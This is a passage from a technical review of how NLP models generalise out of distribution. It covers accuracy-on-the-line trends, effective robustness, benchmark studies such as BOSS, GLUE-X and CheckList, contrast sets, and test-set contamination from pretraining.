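| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

A slope of 1.36 means that a model 10 points better on SQuAD tends to be 13.6 points better on Amazon reviews. Every model scores lower on the reviews than on SQuAD, but the drop is therefore smaller for better models. Keeping the annotation procedure almost constant removed a common confounder, and human scores dropped only slightly, which suggests that the new questions were not much harder.

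Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used existing datasets instead, which differ in annotation as well as source. They adapted most of their 350 models to SQuAD and tested them on 15 other datasets. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy regardless of architecture, and size made little difference. Models followed the same trend when trained with methods that train fewer parameters, such as LoRA, or with two methods meant to improve robustness.

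Models that used in-context learning, or no examples at all, did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. For two GPT-style models, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 reduced this advantage on the other datasets. A line fitted to fine-tuned models will therefore poorly predict the accuracy of a model adapted in another way.

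### Effective robustness

If better ID models usually do better OOD, a new training method can raise the OOD score just by raising the ID score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to separate the two. They fit a baseline β to models without any special robustness training and define

ρ(f) = acc(f, Q) − β(acc(f, P)).

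A line fitted on probit axes predicts OOD accuracy β(x) = Φ(a Φ⁻¹(x) + b) from ID accuracy x. A hypothetical line with slope 1 and offset −0.5 predicts 63.4% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% ID accuracy, and 78.3% for one with 90%. If the first model actually scores 75% OOD and the second 76%, their effective robustness is +11.6 and −2.3 points. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but it scores lower than the line predicts from its ID accuracy.

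Positive effective robustness does not make a model useful. Suppose a two-label model scores 90% ID and 78.3% OOD, which puts it on the line, and we replace half of its answers with coin flips. Its scores fall to 70% and 64.1%. The line predicts only 51.0% OOD at 70% ID, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about +13 points. Miller and colleagues (2021) describe this trick, and Taori and colleagues guard against it by also reporting relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes, which is −14.2 points in this example.

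Effective robustness also depends on the baseline. If the line doesn't fit the baseline models closely, ρ will mostly reflect scatter. These models should have the same training task and kind of adaptation as the model under study. Their ID scores should also span that model's score, since extending the line beyond them is guesswork. If the trend is bent or V-shaped, the distance from a straight line has no clear meaning.

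### Three patterns in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues looked for trends relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy on the 15 dataset pairs in BOSS. They fine-tuned small, base and large versions of DeBERTa for finding names in text, and of T5 for the other tasks. They also varied the number of training examples and trainable parameters, and tested checkpoints from throughout training. The trends differed by task.

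| Pattern | Where it appears | OOD score as ID score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sentiment, finding names, two of three toxicity pairs | Rises steadily |
| Piecewise linear | Question answering | Rises slowly, then quickly |
| V-shaped | NLI | Falls, then rises |
| Negative | Civil Comments → AdvCivil (toxicity) | Falls |

These categories are rougher than they look. Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer. They also class each sentiment plot as linear because its two lines both rise, although the line mostly from the smallest T5 is flatter than the one from the larger versions.

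Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bend in question answering appears because models first learn shortcuts, which help on SQuAD but not elsewhere, and only later learn the task. A simpler explanation is that they plotted untransformed scores. Their final T5 model scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on AdversarialQA, a set of questions written to fool models. A straight line with slope 1 on probit axes that passes through this point gives about 7 on AdversarialQA for a SQuAD score of 50, and 27 for a score of 80. The AdversarialQA score therefore rises by 20 points as the SQuAD score goes from 50 to 80, and by 24 as it goes from 80 to 93. On untransformed axes, this line would bend even if what the models learn never changed.

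Adversarial filtering can also produce a bend in the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues found one on ImageNet-A, which contains only images that a particular network had misclassified. Models weaker than that network scored near chance, and accuracy rose rapidly among stronger models. The same effect could occur on AdversarialQA, but not on NewsQA and SearchQA, the other two question-answering sets in BOSS.

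A change of axes cannot explain the V shape in NLI, because the probit transform preserves the order of accuracies. Yuan and colleagues propose that models of middling ability learn a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap, and that better models learn not to rely on it. The later rise fits their results for larger models. T5-3B scored only 1.2 points higher than the final T5 model on MNLI, but 9.8 points higher on ANLI. However, the V on ANLI is shallow, and its accuracies are close to chance, between about 28% and 38%.

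The idea that models learn shortcuts first is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by splitting an OOD set into examples where a known shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one, then scoring every checkpoint of a single training run on both parts. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between the two scores should widen as OOD accuracy falls, and the second score should recover as OOD accuracy rises. A stronger test would repeat the fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This fall and recovery in OOD accuracy should then shrink or disappear. If it persists, the cause is either another shortcut or something other than shortcuts.

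Yuan and colleagues also attribute the negative trend on AdvCivil to shortcuts, but their other results suggest that label proportions could produce it. They made AdvCivil by automatically altering comments from Civil Comments to fool a model. Without fine-tuning, T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt scored 89.7% and 20.2%. We would expect these scores if T0-3B called almost every comment toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost every comment benign, and about 90% of the Civil Comments test set and 20% of AdvCivil were benign.

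If most Civil Comments examples are benign and most AdvCivil examples are toxic, a model that leans towards "benign" gains accuracy on Civil Comments and loses it on AdvCivil. Models that ignored the text and answered "toxic" at different fixed rates would form a downward-sloping straight line when accuracy on one dataset is plotted against accuracy on the other, even though none of them used a shortcut. Computing accuracy separately for toxic and benign comments, then averaging the two, would remove this effect and show whether a negative trend remains.

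### How a choice of models can hide an inverse trend

Whether a trend is positive or negative can depend on how the models differ. Suppose a model follows a shortcut on a share w of examples and judges the rest on their meaning, with accuracy a. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time in distribution and 30% out of distribution,

ID = (1 − w)a + 0.9w and OOD = (1 − w)a + 0.3w.

When *a* is 80%, raising *w* from 0 to 0.5 raises ID accuracy from 80% to 85% but lowers OOD accuracy from 80% to 55%. When *w* is 0.5, raising *a* from 70% to 90% raises ID accuracy from 80% to 90% and OOD accuracy from 50% to 60%. A study whose models differ mainly in *a* will therefore find that ID and OOD accuracy rise together, even though all of the models would do better out of distribution without the shortcut.

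Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends in this way. They took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The trade-off was also clear in a further 24,000 classifiers, which they trained to rely on different features from one another. But when they plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, with all the networks together, the points formed a vertical line and showed no inverse trend.

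Teney and colleagues found inverse trends to varying degrees on four of five other datasets. They also noticed that in other researchers' published NLI results, methods with higher ID scores did worse on three OOD benchmarks. The same researchers' question-answering results, with milder shifts, showed a positive trend. Teney and colleagues suggest that larger shifts make more features misleading and an inverse trend more likely.

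Their evidence shows that inverse trends exist in real data, but they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common these trends are. Their most detailed experiment used images and retrained only one layer, so it is weak evidence of how often fully fine-tuned language models face the same trade-off. Their criticism of method applies more widely. Researchers who keep only the checkpoint with the best ID score discard any checkpoint with lower ID accuracy but a better OOD score. GLUE-X selects checkpoints this way, so its results cannot show whether a trade-off occurred during training.

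### Correlations in GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues report that ID and OOD scores correlate on most GLUE-X tasks but are "inversely correlated" on MRPC, which they suggest is possible when test samples are limited. In their appendix, they instead describe the linear correlation on MRPC and QQP as extremely weak. Neither description matches the scores they publish for 19 fine-tuned models, which give correlations of +0.60 for MRPC and +0.71 for QQP. Both are lower than the +0.98 for MNLI, where one of the three OOD sets is the mismatched section, which is very similar to the ID data.

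GLUE-X is therefore poor evidence for inverse trends, but its MRPC results show that a model's OOD rank can differ greatly from its ID rank. T5-small ranks fifteenth of 19 models on MRPC itself but second on its OOD sets. The three T5 models take the top three OOD places despite their different sizes, so something they share, perhaps their pretraining data, probably matters more here than ID accuracy.

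On the macro-averages, the correlation is 0.96. A straight line through the 19 models is

predicted OOD average = 1.195 × GLUE average − 33.2,

on ordinary axes, because a macro-average of different metrics is not an accuracy. ELECTRA-base and T5-base both average 85.92 on GLUE, so the line predicts 69.5 for each. ELECTRA-base actually scored 67.78 and T5-base 70.05, which puts them 1.7 points below the line and 0.6 above it.

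| Task | ELECTRA-base, ID → OOD | T5-base, ID → OOD | T5-base's OOD lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.5 → 90.4 | 94.5 → 93.5 | 3.1 |
| MNLI | 87.1 → 75.3 | 86.6 → 73.8 | −1.6 |
| QNLI | 92.1 → 78.1 | 93.1 → 80.3 | 2.2 |
| RTE | 80.1 → 74.0 | 83.4 → 73.9 | −0.2 |
| MRPC | 91.1 → 59.5 | 91.2 → 70.9 | 11.4 |
| QQP | 89.4 → 66.6 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 6.7 |
| STS-B | 86.1 → 77.1 | 86.8 → 75.0 | −2.1 |
| CoLA | 70.0 → 21.2 | 61.7 → 19.9 | −1.3 |

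T5-base and ELECTRA-base have equal GLUE averages but different strengths. In distribution, T5-base is ahead on six of the eight tasks, but ELECTRA-base's 8.2-point lead on CoLA cancels this out. Out of distribution, each model is ahead on four tasks. Almost all of T5-base's overall lead comes from the two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, and the models' averages over the other six are within 0.1 points of each other. This is good evidence that T5-base transfers better between these paraphrase datasets, but weak evidence that it generalises better overall.

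### What the correlation can predict about one model

The correlation is useful for a rough forecast. The 19 models typically lie about 1 point from the fitted line. For a new model from the same population with a GLUE average of 85.92, the 95% prediction interval for its GLUE-X average is about 67.3 to 71.7. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 19 models belong to a few families and are not independent.

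The correlation is much less useful for choosing between good models. It is high partly because the ID scores range widely, from 79.3 to 89.2. Among the five models with GLUE averages between 85 and 87.1, it falls to 0.62, and the line predicts the same OOD accuracy for any two models with the same average. The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if we changed one model, for example by training it longer. Longer training moved models along the line in Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but in Teney and colleagues' Camelyon17 experiments it raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

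A line fitted to one pair of datasets also does not show how a model's score will change between other datasets. Calderon and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between NLI models' scores on their training genre and on a new genre. This is compatible with the high correlations above because they compared scores across many pairs of genres of varying difficulty, whereas a line like Miller's is fitted to the scores of many models on a single pair.

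Some researchers have recently looked for better predictors inside a single model. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict whether each individual answer will be right. Methods that used the internal features that cause the model's answers held up better under a shift than methods that used other features. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that a measurement made before fine-tuning predicts which kinds of fact a model will generalise afterwards. The correlation across 17 kinds of fact averaged about 0.87 over ten models. Such predictors can also fail because of shortcuts. On image data, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that existing methods for predicting OOD performance fail when the test groups involve strong spurious correlations.

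Boglioni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on MNLI and SNLI, treat ID performance as a confounder. Two OOD scores can rise together only because both rise with ID performance, so the researchers control for it statistically before testing whether performance on one OOD set correlates with performance on another.

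## Does passing one out-of-distribution test mean a model will pass another?

A model that passes one OOD test can fail another badly. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter language model OPT-30B on SNLI, it scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. If researchers had used only one of these tests, their conclusion about whether the model generalises well would have depended on which one they chose.

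Boglioni and colleagues studied four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from 2022, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 2024. They fine-tuned each model on 128, 64 or 32 examples of SNLI or MNLI, leaving out neutral pairs. The correct answer was "Yes" for entailment and "No" otherwise. They then tested the models on held-out data and on seven other NLI sets. The table shows accuracies for the largest model of each family after training on 128 examples, averaged over three runs. The column headings name the training set.

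| Test set | OPT-30B, SNLI | OLMo2-32B, SNLI | OPT-30B, MNLI | OLMo2-32B, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1 (ID) | 98.0 (ID) | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 | 89.0 (ID) | 87.4 (ID) |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |

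After training on SNLI, OPT and OLMo2 score within two points of each other on SNLI, MNLI and RTE. But OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, while OLMo2 leads by 22 on WNLI and 20 on PAWS, so which model seems to generalise better depends on the test set. Boglioni and colleagues note that for every test set, at least one model generalises successfully. This overstates the results on HANS, where the best score of any model trained on 128 examples was 66.7%.

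### Partial correlation between test sets

To control for ID performance, Boglioni and colleagues computed partial correlations, which remove the part of each OOD score that ID performance predicts.

At each checkpoint t, they recorded the ID score s_t and the score s_t^d on each OOD set d. For each OOD set, they fitted a curve f^d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and took the residual

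e_t^d = s_t^d − f^d(s_t).

A positive residual means that the model did better on d than its ID score predicts. This resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of many different models. The partial correlation between OOD sets A and B is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of their residuals,

ρ(A, B) = corr(e^A, e^B).

Here is an example with invented scores at four checkpoints, using a straight line for each prediction.

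| ID score | A | A predicted | A residual | B | B predicted | B residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 52 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 61 | 56 | +5 |
| 80 | 66 | 68 | −2 | 61 | 62 | −1 |
| 90 | 78 | 76 | +2 | 67 | 68 | −1 |

Scores on A and B correlate at +0.83 because both rise with the ID score. The residuals correlate at −0.67, so a checkpoint that does better than expected on A tends to do worse than expected on B.

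In the real data, Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not get stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no systematic difference. The main analysis used flexible curves for the predictions, but straight lines gave similar results. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two OOD sets depends on the model and the training data as well as on the sets themselves.

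### How strong is the evidence?

Noise could also make the signs vary. Seven OOD sets form 21 pairs, so seven models and two training sets give 294 correlations for each number of training examples. If all the true correlations were zero, about half of the estimates would still be negative. Boglioni and colleagues report no significance tests, and each correlation comes from the checkpoints of only three runs. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent models would. One could check for noise by computing the correlations separately for each run. If the sign depends on the model, it should usually stay the same when that model is fine-tuned again.

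Scores near chance make the problem worse. After training on 128 examples, the OPT models scored between 46.3% and 50.6% on PAWS and between 49.9% and 52.2% on WNLI. A model that is mostly guessing has little skill that could vary between checkpoints, but its scores can still change if it starts to answer "Yes" more often. This raises scores on test sets where most pairs are entailed and lowers them on the others, so scores on two test sets could correlate positively or negatively. Some models had also barely learned the task they were trained on. For example, OLMo2-13B scored only 61.2% on MNLI.

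The set-up also limits the conclusions. All the datasets are for NLI, and a model trained on 128 examples may rely on different shortcuts from one trained on hundreds of thousands. Removing neutral pairs avoids some conflicts between labelling conventions, but it means the models never have to distinguish a contradiction from a statement that the premise neither entails nor contradicts.

The accuracies are stronger evidence than the correlations. OPT-30B's 36-point difference between MNLI and PAWS is far larger than the variation between its runs, which was about four points on each set. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since PAWS asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, and one sentence can entail another without paraphrasing it. But OLMo2-32B scored 69.6% on PAWS after the same training, so the labels cannot explain all of OPT-30B's failure.

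### Do different benchmarks rank models alike?

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) studied whether different tests of compositional generalisation rank models in the same order, which matters to anyone using the tests to choose a model. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The models had to turn sentences into database queries, logical formulas or sequences of actions. In SCAN, for example, the input "turn left after jump twice" should produce two jumps and then a left turn. These tasks are not NLI, although Boglioni and colleagues describe the work as a study of NLI.

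Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 train–test splits from four datasets. For each pair of splits, they measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ,

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22. Ignoring ties, this means that two splits agree on which of two models is better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. Sun and colleagues also compared each split with itself across different training runs. This gave an average of 0.76, or about 88% agreement, so variation between runs explains only a small part of the disagreement. Boglioni and colleagues' study lacks a comparison of this kind.

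Models that score similarly on one out-of-distribution test can score very differently on another. The two pretrained models, T5 and BART, scored 82.9% and 78.6% on the compositional test of the COGS dataset. On the SCAN split that tests new uses of the command "jump", T5 scored 95.0% and BART scored 0.4%.

Rankings agreed better between datasets written by people (τ = 0.54) than between those generated by rules (0.22). Datasets that tested the same kind of generalisation did not always agree, and the average τ was only 0.16 among the four that tested whether models could handle longer examples than those in training. Several of the highest values were between a compositional split and an ordinary random split, so an in-distribution test sometimes predicted the ranking on an out-of-distribution test better than other out-of-distribution tests did.

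These results do not apply directly to GLUE. Only one of the 15 possible model pairs contains two pretrained models, and the ranking of pretrained models on NLI or sentiment tests might be more stable.

### Test sets that models already pass

If models already do as well on an out-of-distribution test set as on in-distribution data, passing it is little evidence of how they will do on harder shifts. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, looked for such sets among those researchers were using. They collected train–test splits from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022 and kept the 101 with a frequently used training set. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

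On 14 of the splits, at least one model scored above 90% in distribution and lost no more than three points out of distribution. At least half of these 14 are for sentiment analysis. The table shows the model with the smallest drop on each of several splits, including some where no model met both conditions.

| Training → test data | Model | ID | OOD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → Amazon reviews | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 94.9 | +2.5 |
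| SST-2 → IMDb | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 | −0.7 |
| MNLI → SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 | −1.3 |
| QQP → Twitter paraphrases | OPT-125M | 88.8 | 85.6 | −3.2 |
| MNLI → dialogue NLI | GPT-2 | 81.7 | 66.9 | −14.8 |
| QQP → PAWS | T5-11B | 92.1 | 50.8 | −41.3 |

A split counts as solved if the best of 19 models passes it. One success shows that fine-tuning can overcome the shift, so researchers looking for unsolved problems should probably use other data. But one success does not show that a typical model would pass. The model that passed on MNLI → SNLI has 11 billion parameters, and a smaller one might still lose many points.

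Taking the best of many models also favours lucky results. Suppose every model's true drop is four points, and each measured drop has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. One model then has a 16% chance of appearing to lose three points or less, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of 19 models will. In practice, the errors are partly shared, because all the models are tested on the same examples. Gupta and colleagues also averaged most models over three runs, which reduces the error. The number of runs they report implies that three models had only one run. These were probably the largest, including T5-11B, which had the smallest drop on several splits.

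Choosing the model with the smallest drop can also favour weak models. GPT-2 has the smallest drop on dialogue NLI partly because it scored only 81.7% on MNLI, so its score had less room to fall. The 14 solved splits avoid this problem because a model had to score above 90% in distribution to qualify.

Test sets that models already handle well can also inflate a benchmark's average. Gupta and colleagues point out that GLUE-X tests MNLI models on SNLI and the mismatched section of MNLI, where good models lose little accuracy, but not on dialogue NLI.

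### Challenge sets that still caused failures

Gupta and colleagues checked whether challenge sets were still hard, considering only models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy. Sentiment models passed their tests, but NLI and paraphrase models often failed. The best NLI scores on ANLI's three rounds were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%, and the best score on the QQP part of PAWS was 50.9%.

A model can even pass one part of a challenge set and fail the rest. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% for lexical overlap but 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents. In each part, half of the examples support the shortcut, so a model could score 70% by getting all of those right and only 40% of the others. (Gupta and colleagues also give 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole. This must be an error, since the three parts are equally large and their best scores average 80.1%.)

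Changing the training data helped more than choosing among the 19 models. When Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that people and a language model wrote together, it scored 99.0% on lexical overlap, 97.8% on subsequences and 79.1% on constituents. Its in-distribution accuracy on WANLI was 78.3%, below the 85% requirement, and it still scored only 52.7% on the third round of ANLI.

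The models that Gupta and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, so these results do not show how newer models would do on the same sets.

### Contrast sets

A new-domain test mostly contains ordinary examples, and a shortcut may work on most of them. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a test that stays in the original domain. Experts take an example from an existing test set and make small changes that usually reverse its label. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one IMDb review, "it all fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" became "it creates a deep connection with the audience", along with a few similar changes. Most of the review stays the same, so a model that relies on an artefact in the unchanged text will give both versions the same label.

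The main score is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets everything right. For K contrast sets C₁ to C_K,

consistency = (1/K) × (number of sets C_k where f(x) = y for every (x, y) in C_k).

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. The table gives results for four of them: accuracy for the first two, F1 for Quoref, and the share of correct attachments for the parser.

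| Task | Model | Edits per original | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | BERT | 1.0 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | RoBERTa | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading comprehension (Quoref) | XLNet | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Grammatical parsing | Biaffine parser | 1.0 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edits could have made the examples harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered examples from four datasets themselves, and nobody answered a set they had written. Their accuracy on IMDb was 94.3% on the original examples and 93.9% on the edited ones, while BERT's fell by 9.6 points. On Quoref, their F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so greater difficulty probably explains part of the model's 15-point drop.

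The parsing result shows what a new-domain test could miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser rarely changed its answer when the phrase changed, apparently because it consistently favoured one of the two words, which would usually be right in ordinary text. The same kind of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard test. An ordinary test set, even from a new domain, would seldom contain two sentences that share the words "demanded talks with" but have different structures.

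### What a consistency score can show

Consistency counts a set as correct only if the model gets every example in it right, so it is lower than accuracy even for a model with no particular weakness. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its consistency is 81% on sets of two and 59% on sets of five. Consistency scores are therefore not comparable between datasets with different set sizes. BoolQ's 59.0% is lower than IMDb's 77.8%, but a BoolQ set contains almost six examples on average and an IMDb set only two.

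*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) therefore compares a model's consistency with what equally accurate models could achieve. If every set has two examples and a model's accuracy, a, is at least 50%, its consistency must be between 2a − 1 and a. A model with 80% accuracy and 78% consistency is close to its maximum of 80%, while one with 90% accuracy and 82% consistency is close to its minimum of 80%. The second model has higher consistency, but its errors are spread over almost as many sets as possible. Johnson and Marasović found that this comparison can change which model looks more consistent.

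The same reasoning applies to BERT's IMDb result. If its accuracy on the 488 original reviews was close to 93.8%, its consistency was about as low as its accuracies allow, so it rarely got both reviews in a pair wrong. When it got only one wrong and the edit had reversed the label, it must have given both versions the same answer, as a model that missed the edit would.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal failures but cannot prove that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit. The results also depend on which edits the experts think of. Writing 1,000 edited examples took 17 to 50 hours for most datasets. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, since they know best what it should test.

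Later models improved unevenly. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, whose training included most of these tasks, and found much higher consistency than in 2020 on IMDb, Quoref and two other datasets. On BoolQ and DROP, consistency did not improve as much as accuracy. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help on any dataset.

### CheckList

Marco Tulio Ribeiro's team introduced CheckList in 2020. Researchers using this method list the basic abilities that a task requires and write many simple examples for each. CheckList has three types of test, and Gupta and colleagues used it on models trained on QQP.

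| Type | What it checks | QQP example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with known answers | "Is Adam Ward a historian?" / "Is Adam Ward an aspiring historian?" → not duplicates |
| Invariance | The prediction stays the same after a harmless edit | Change "$100" to "$103" in both questions |
| Directional expectation | The prediction changes as it should | Change "Hillary Clinton" to "Diana Clinton" in one question → not duplicates |

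All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP itself, but their accuracy on the CheckList tests was much lower, down to 51% for OPT-125M. Every model scored 95% or less on more than half of the 53 tests. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off, and on some tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next. On seven tests, every model scored 60% or less. One of these tests changed the first name in only one question of a pair. Real question pairs rarely differ only by a name, so a model could ignore names and still do well on questions from another website.

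CheckList also has weaknesses. The overall score depends on which tests the researchers write and how many they devote to each ability, so it does not estimate how often a model fails in use. Passing a test is evidence only about the sentence patterns in it. A mistake in a pattern's expected answer affects every example made from that pattern. In one of the seven hardest tests, "How can I become less hopeful?" and "How can I become more hopeless?" should count as duplicates, but Gupta and colleagues print the label "not duplicates" beside them. If that label is in the test data and not just a misprint, a model would lose points for answering correctly.

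Automatic edits carry a similar risk. Gupta and colleagues studied five programs that change words or letters until a model gives a wrong answer. By the usual measure, one of them, TextFooler, succeeded on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that GPT-2-XL had classified correctly. The success rate fell to 6% when they counted only edits that kept the correct label, according to GPT-4, and that a separate classifier failed to detect. Part of this fall is due to the classifier, which had been trained on TextFooler's edits. But when one of the researchers checked a sample of the edited MNLI examples by hand, 35% were too garbled or ambiguous to label.

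## Can a test set still be out of distribution for a model pretrained on the web?

Researchers call a test set out of distribution when it differs from the fine-tuning data, but the model's pretraining data may contain the test items, the texts they came from, or other labelled examples of the same task. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, did not know whether pretraining had exposed OPT and OLMo2 to the seven out-of-distribution test sets in their study.

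*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that true OOD data are hard to define for models pretrained on this scale. It therefore trains a small model from scratch on computer-generated stories with practically no typos, then tests it on stories with typos. The typos were certain to be new to the model, but few researchers can afford to pretrain a full-sized model just to control its training data.

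### What pretraining may have exposed

A copy of a test item does most harm when its label comes with it, because the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model would get 70% of an OOD set right, but remembers the answers to a tenth of the items. It will score

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%,

and the drop from its ID score will look three points smaller than it should. If the model remembers items from the ID test set instead, the drop will look larger, and the model will seem less robust than it is.

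*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes labelled copies of test items from input contamination, where the corpus contains an item's text but not its label. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the share of items with an exact match in C4, a large web corpus, ranged from under 2% to over 50% across GLUE tasks. Many other datasets seem to be absent from such corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a search of four corpora for 82 datasets did not find 67 of them.

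Having unlabelled test texts in the pretraining data seems to matter little for classification. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) compares extra pretraining on the test texts with extra pretraining on other texts from the same source. Both improved few-shot classification, and over 25 tasks the other texts helped about as much on average as the test texts themselves.

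Even labelled copies may lose some of their effect once a model is fine-tuned. *Data Contamination* (2022) sets out an experiment to measure this. The researchers put labelled examples into a pretraining corpus, including half of the test set, then fine-tuned the model as usual. The benefit of exposure is

accuracy on the seen half − accuracy on the unseen half.

They measured memorisation separately, before fine-tuning, because a model might store labels without using them later. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites research on programming tasks in which paired contamination substantially affected prompted models but had a limited effect on models fine-tuned afterwards.

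Pretraining on a test set's source texts is a weaker form of exposure. The passages in ANLI come largely from Wikipedia, which is in most models' pretraining data, but annotators wrote the hypotheses later. Exposure to a passage may supply useful facts, but it doesn't reveal whether a new hypothesis follows from it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that ANLI's hypotheses had negligible overlap with C4, while 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses appeared there. Sentiment data are more exposed because reviews on websites often appear beside their star ratings, which can reveal the label.

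Instruction data can add other labelled examples of the task to pretraining. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and trained a model called FLAN on them. Their NLI group included ANLI, RTE, QNLI, SNLI and WNLI. They counted a dataset as unseen only if they had trained on no dataset of the same type, a much stricter rule than OOD studies usually follow.

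Developers now often add FLAN's data to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that FLAN made up 11–17% of the text in OLMo 2's mid-training mixtures. The developers removed FLAN documents that overlapped with their evaluation tasks, but the ten benchmarks on which they report the effects of mid-training include no NLI dataset, so labelled NLI examples could have remained.

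This complicates Boglioni and colleagues' comparison of OLMo2-32B with OPT-30B. OLMo2 did much better than OPT on ANLI and WNLI, which are both in FLAN, and worse on SciTail, which is not in the list above. Exposure might explain part of this pattern. But RTE is also in FLAN, and the two models tied on it after training on SNLI. OLMo2 is also newer, so its lead could have other causes.

Training on examples similar to test items can raise scores even on items the model has never seen. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem as a test item in different words. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related benchmark, where the model scored near chance.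 When only about four training items in 10,000 were duplicates, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10–11 points. They did not test NLI, but similar labelled data could inflate an NLI score in the same way, without any copy of the test set.

### Searching for exposure

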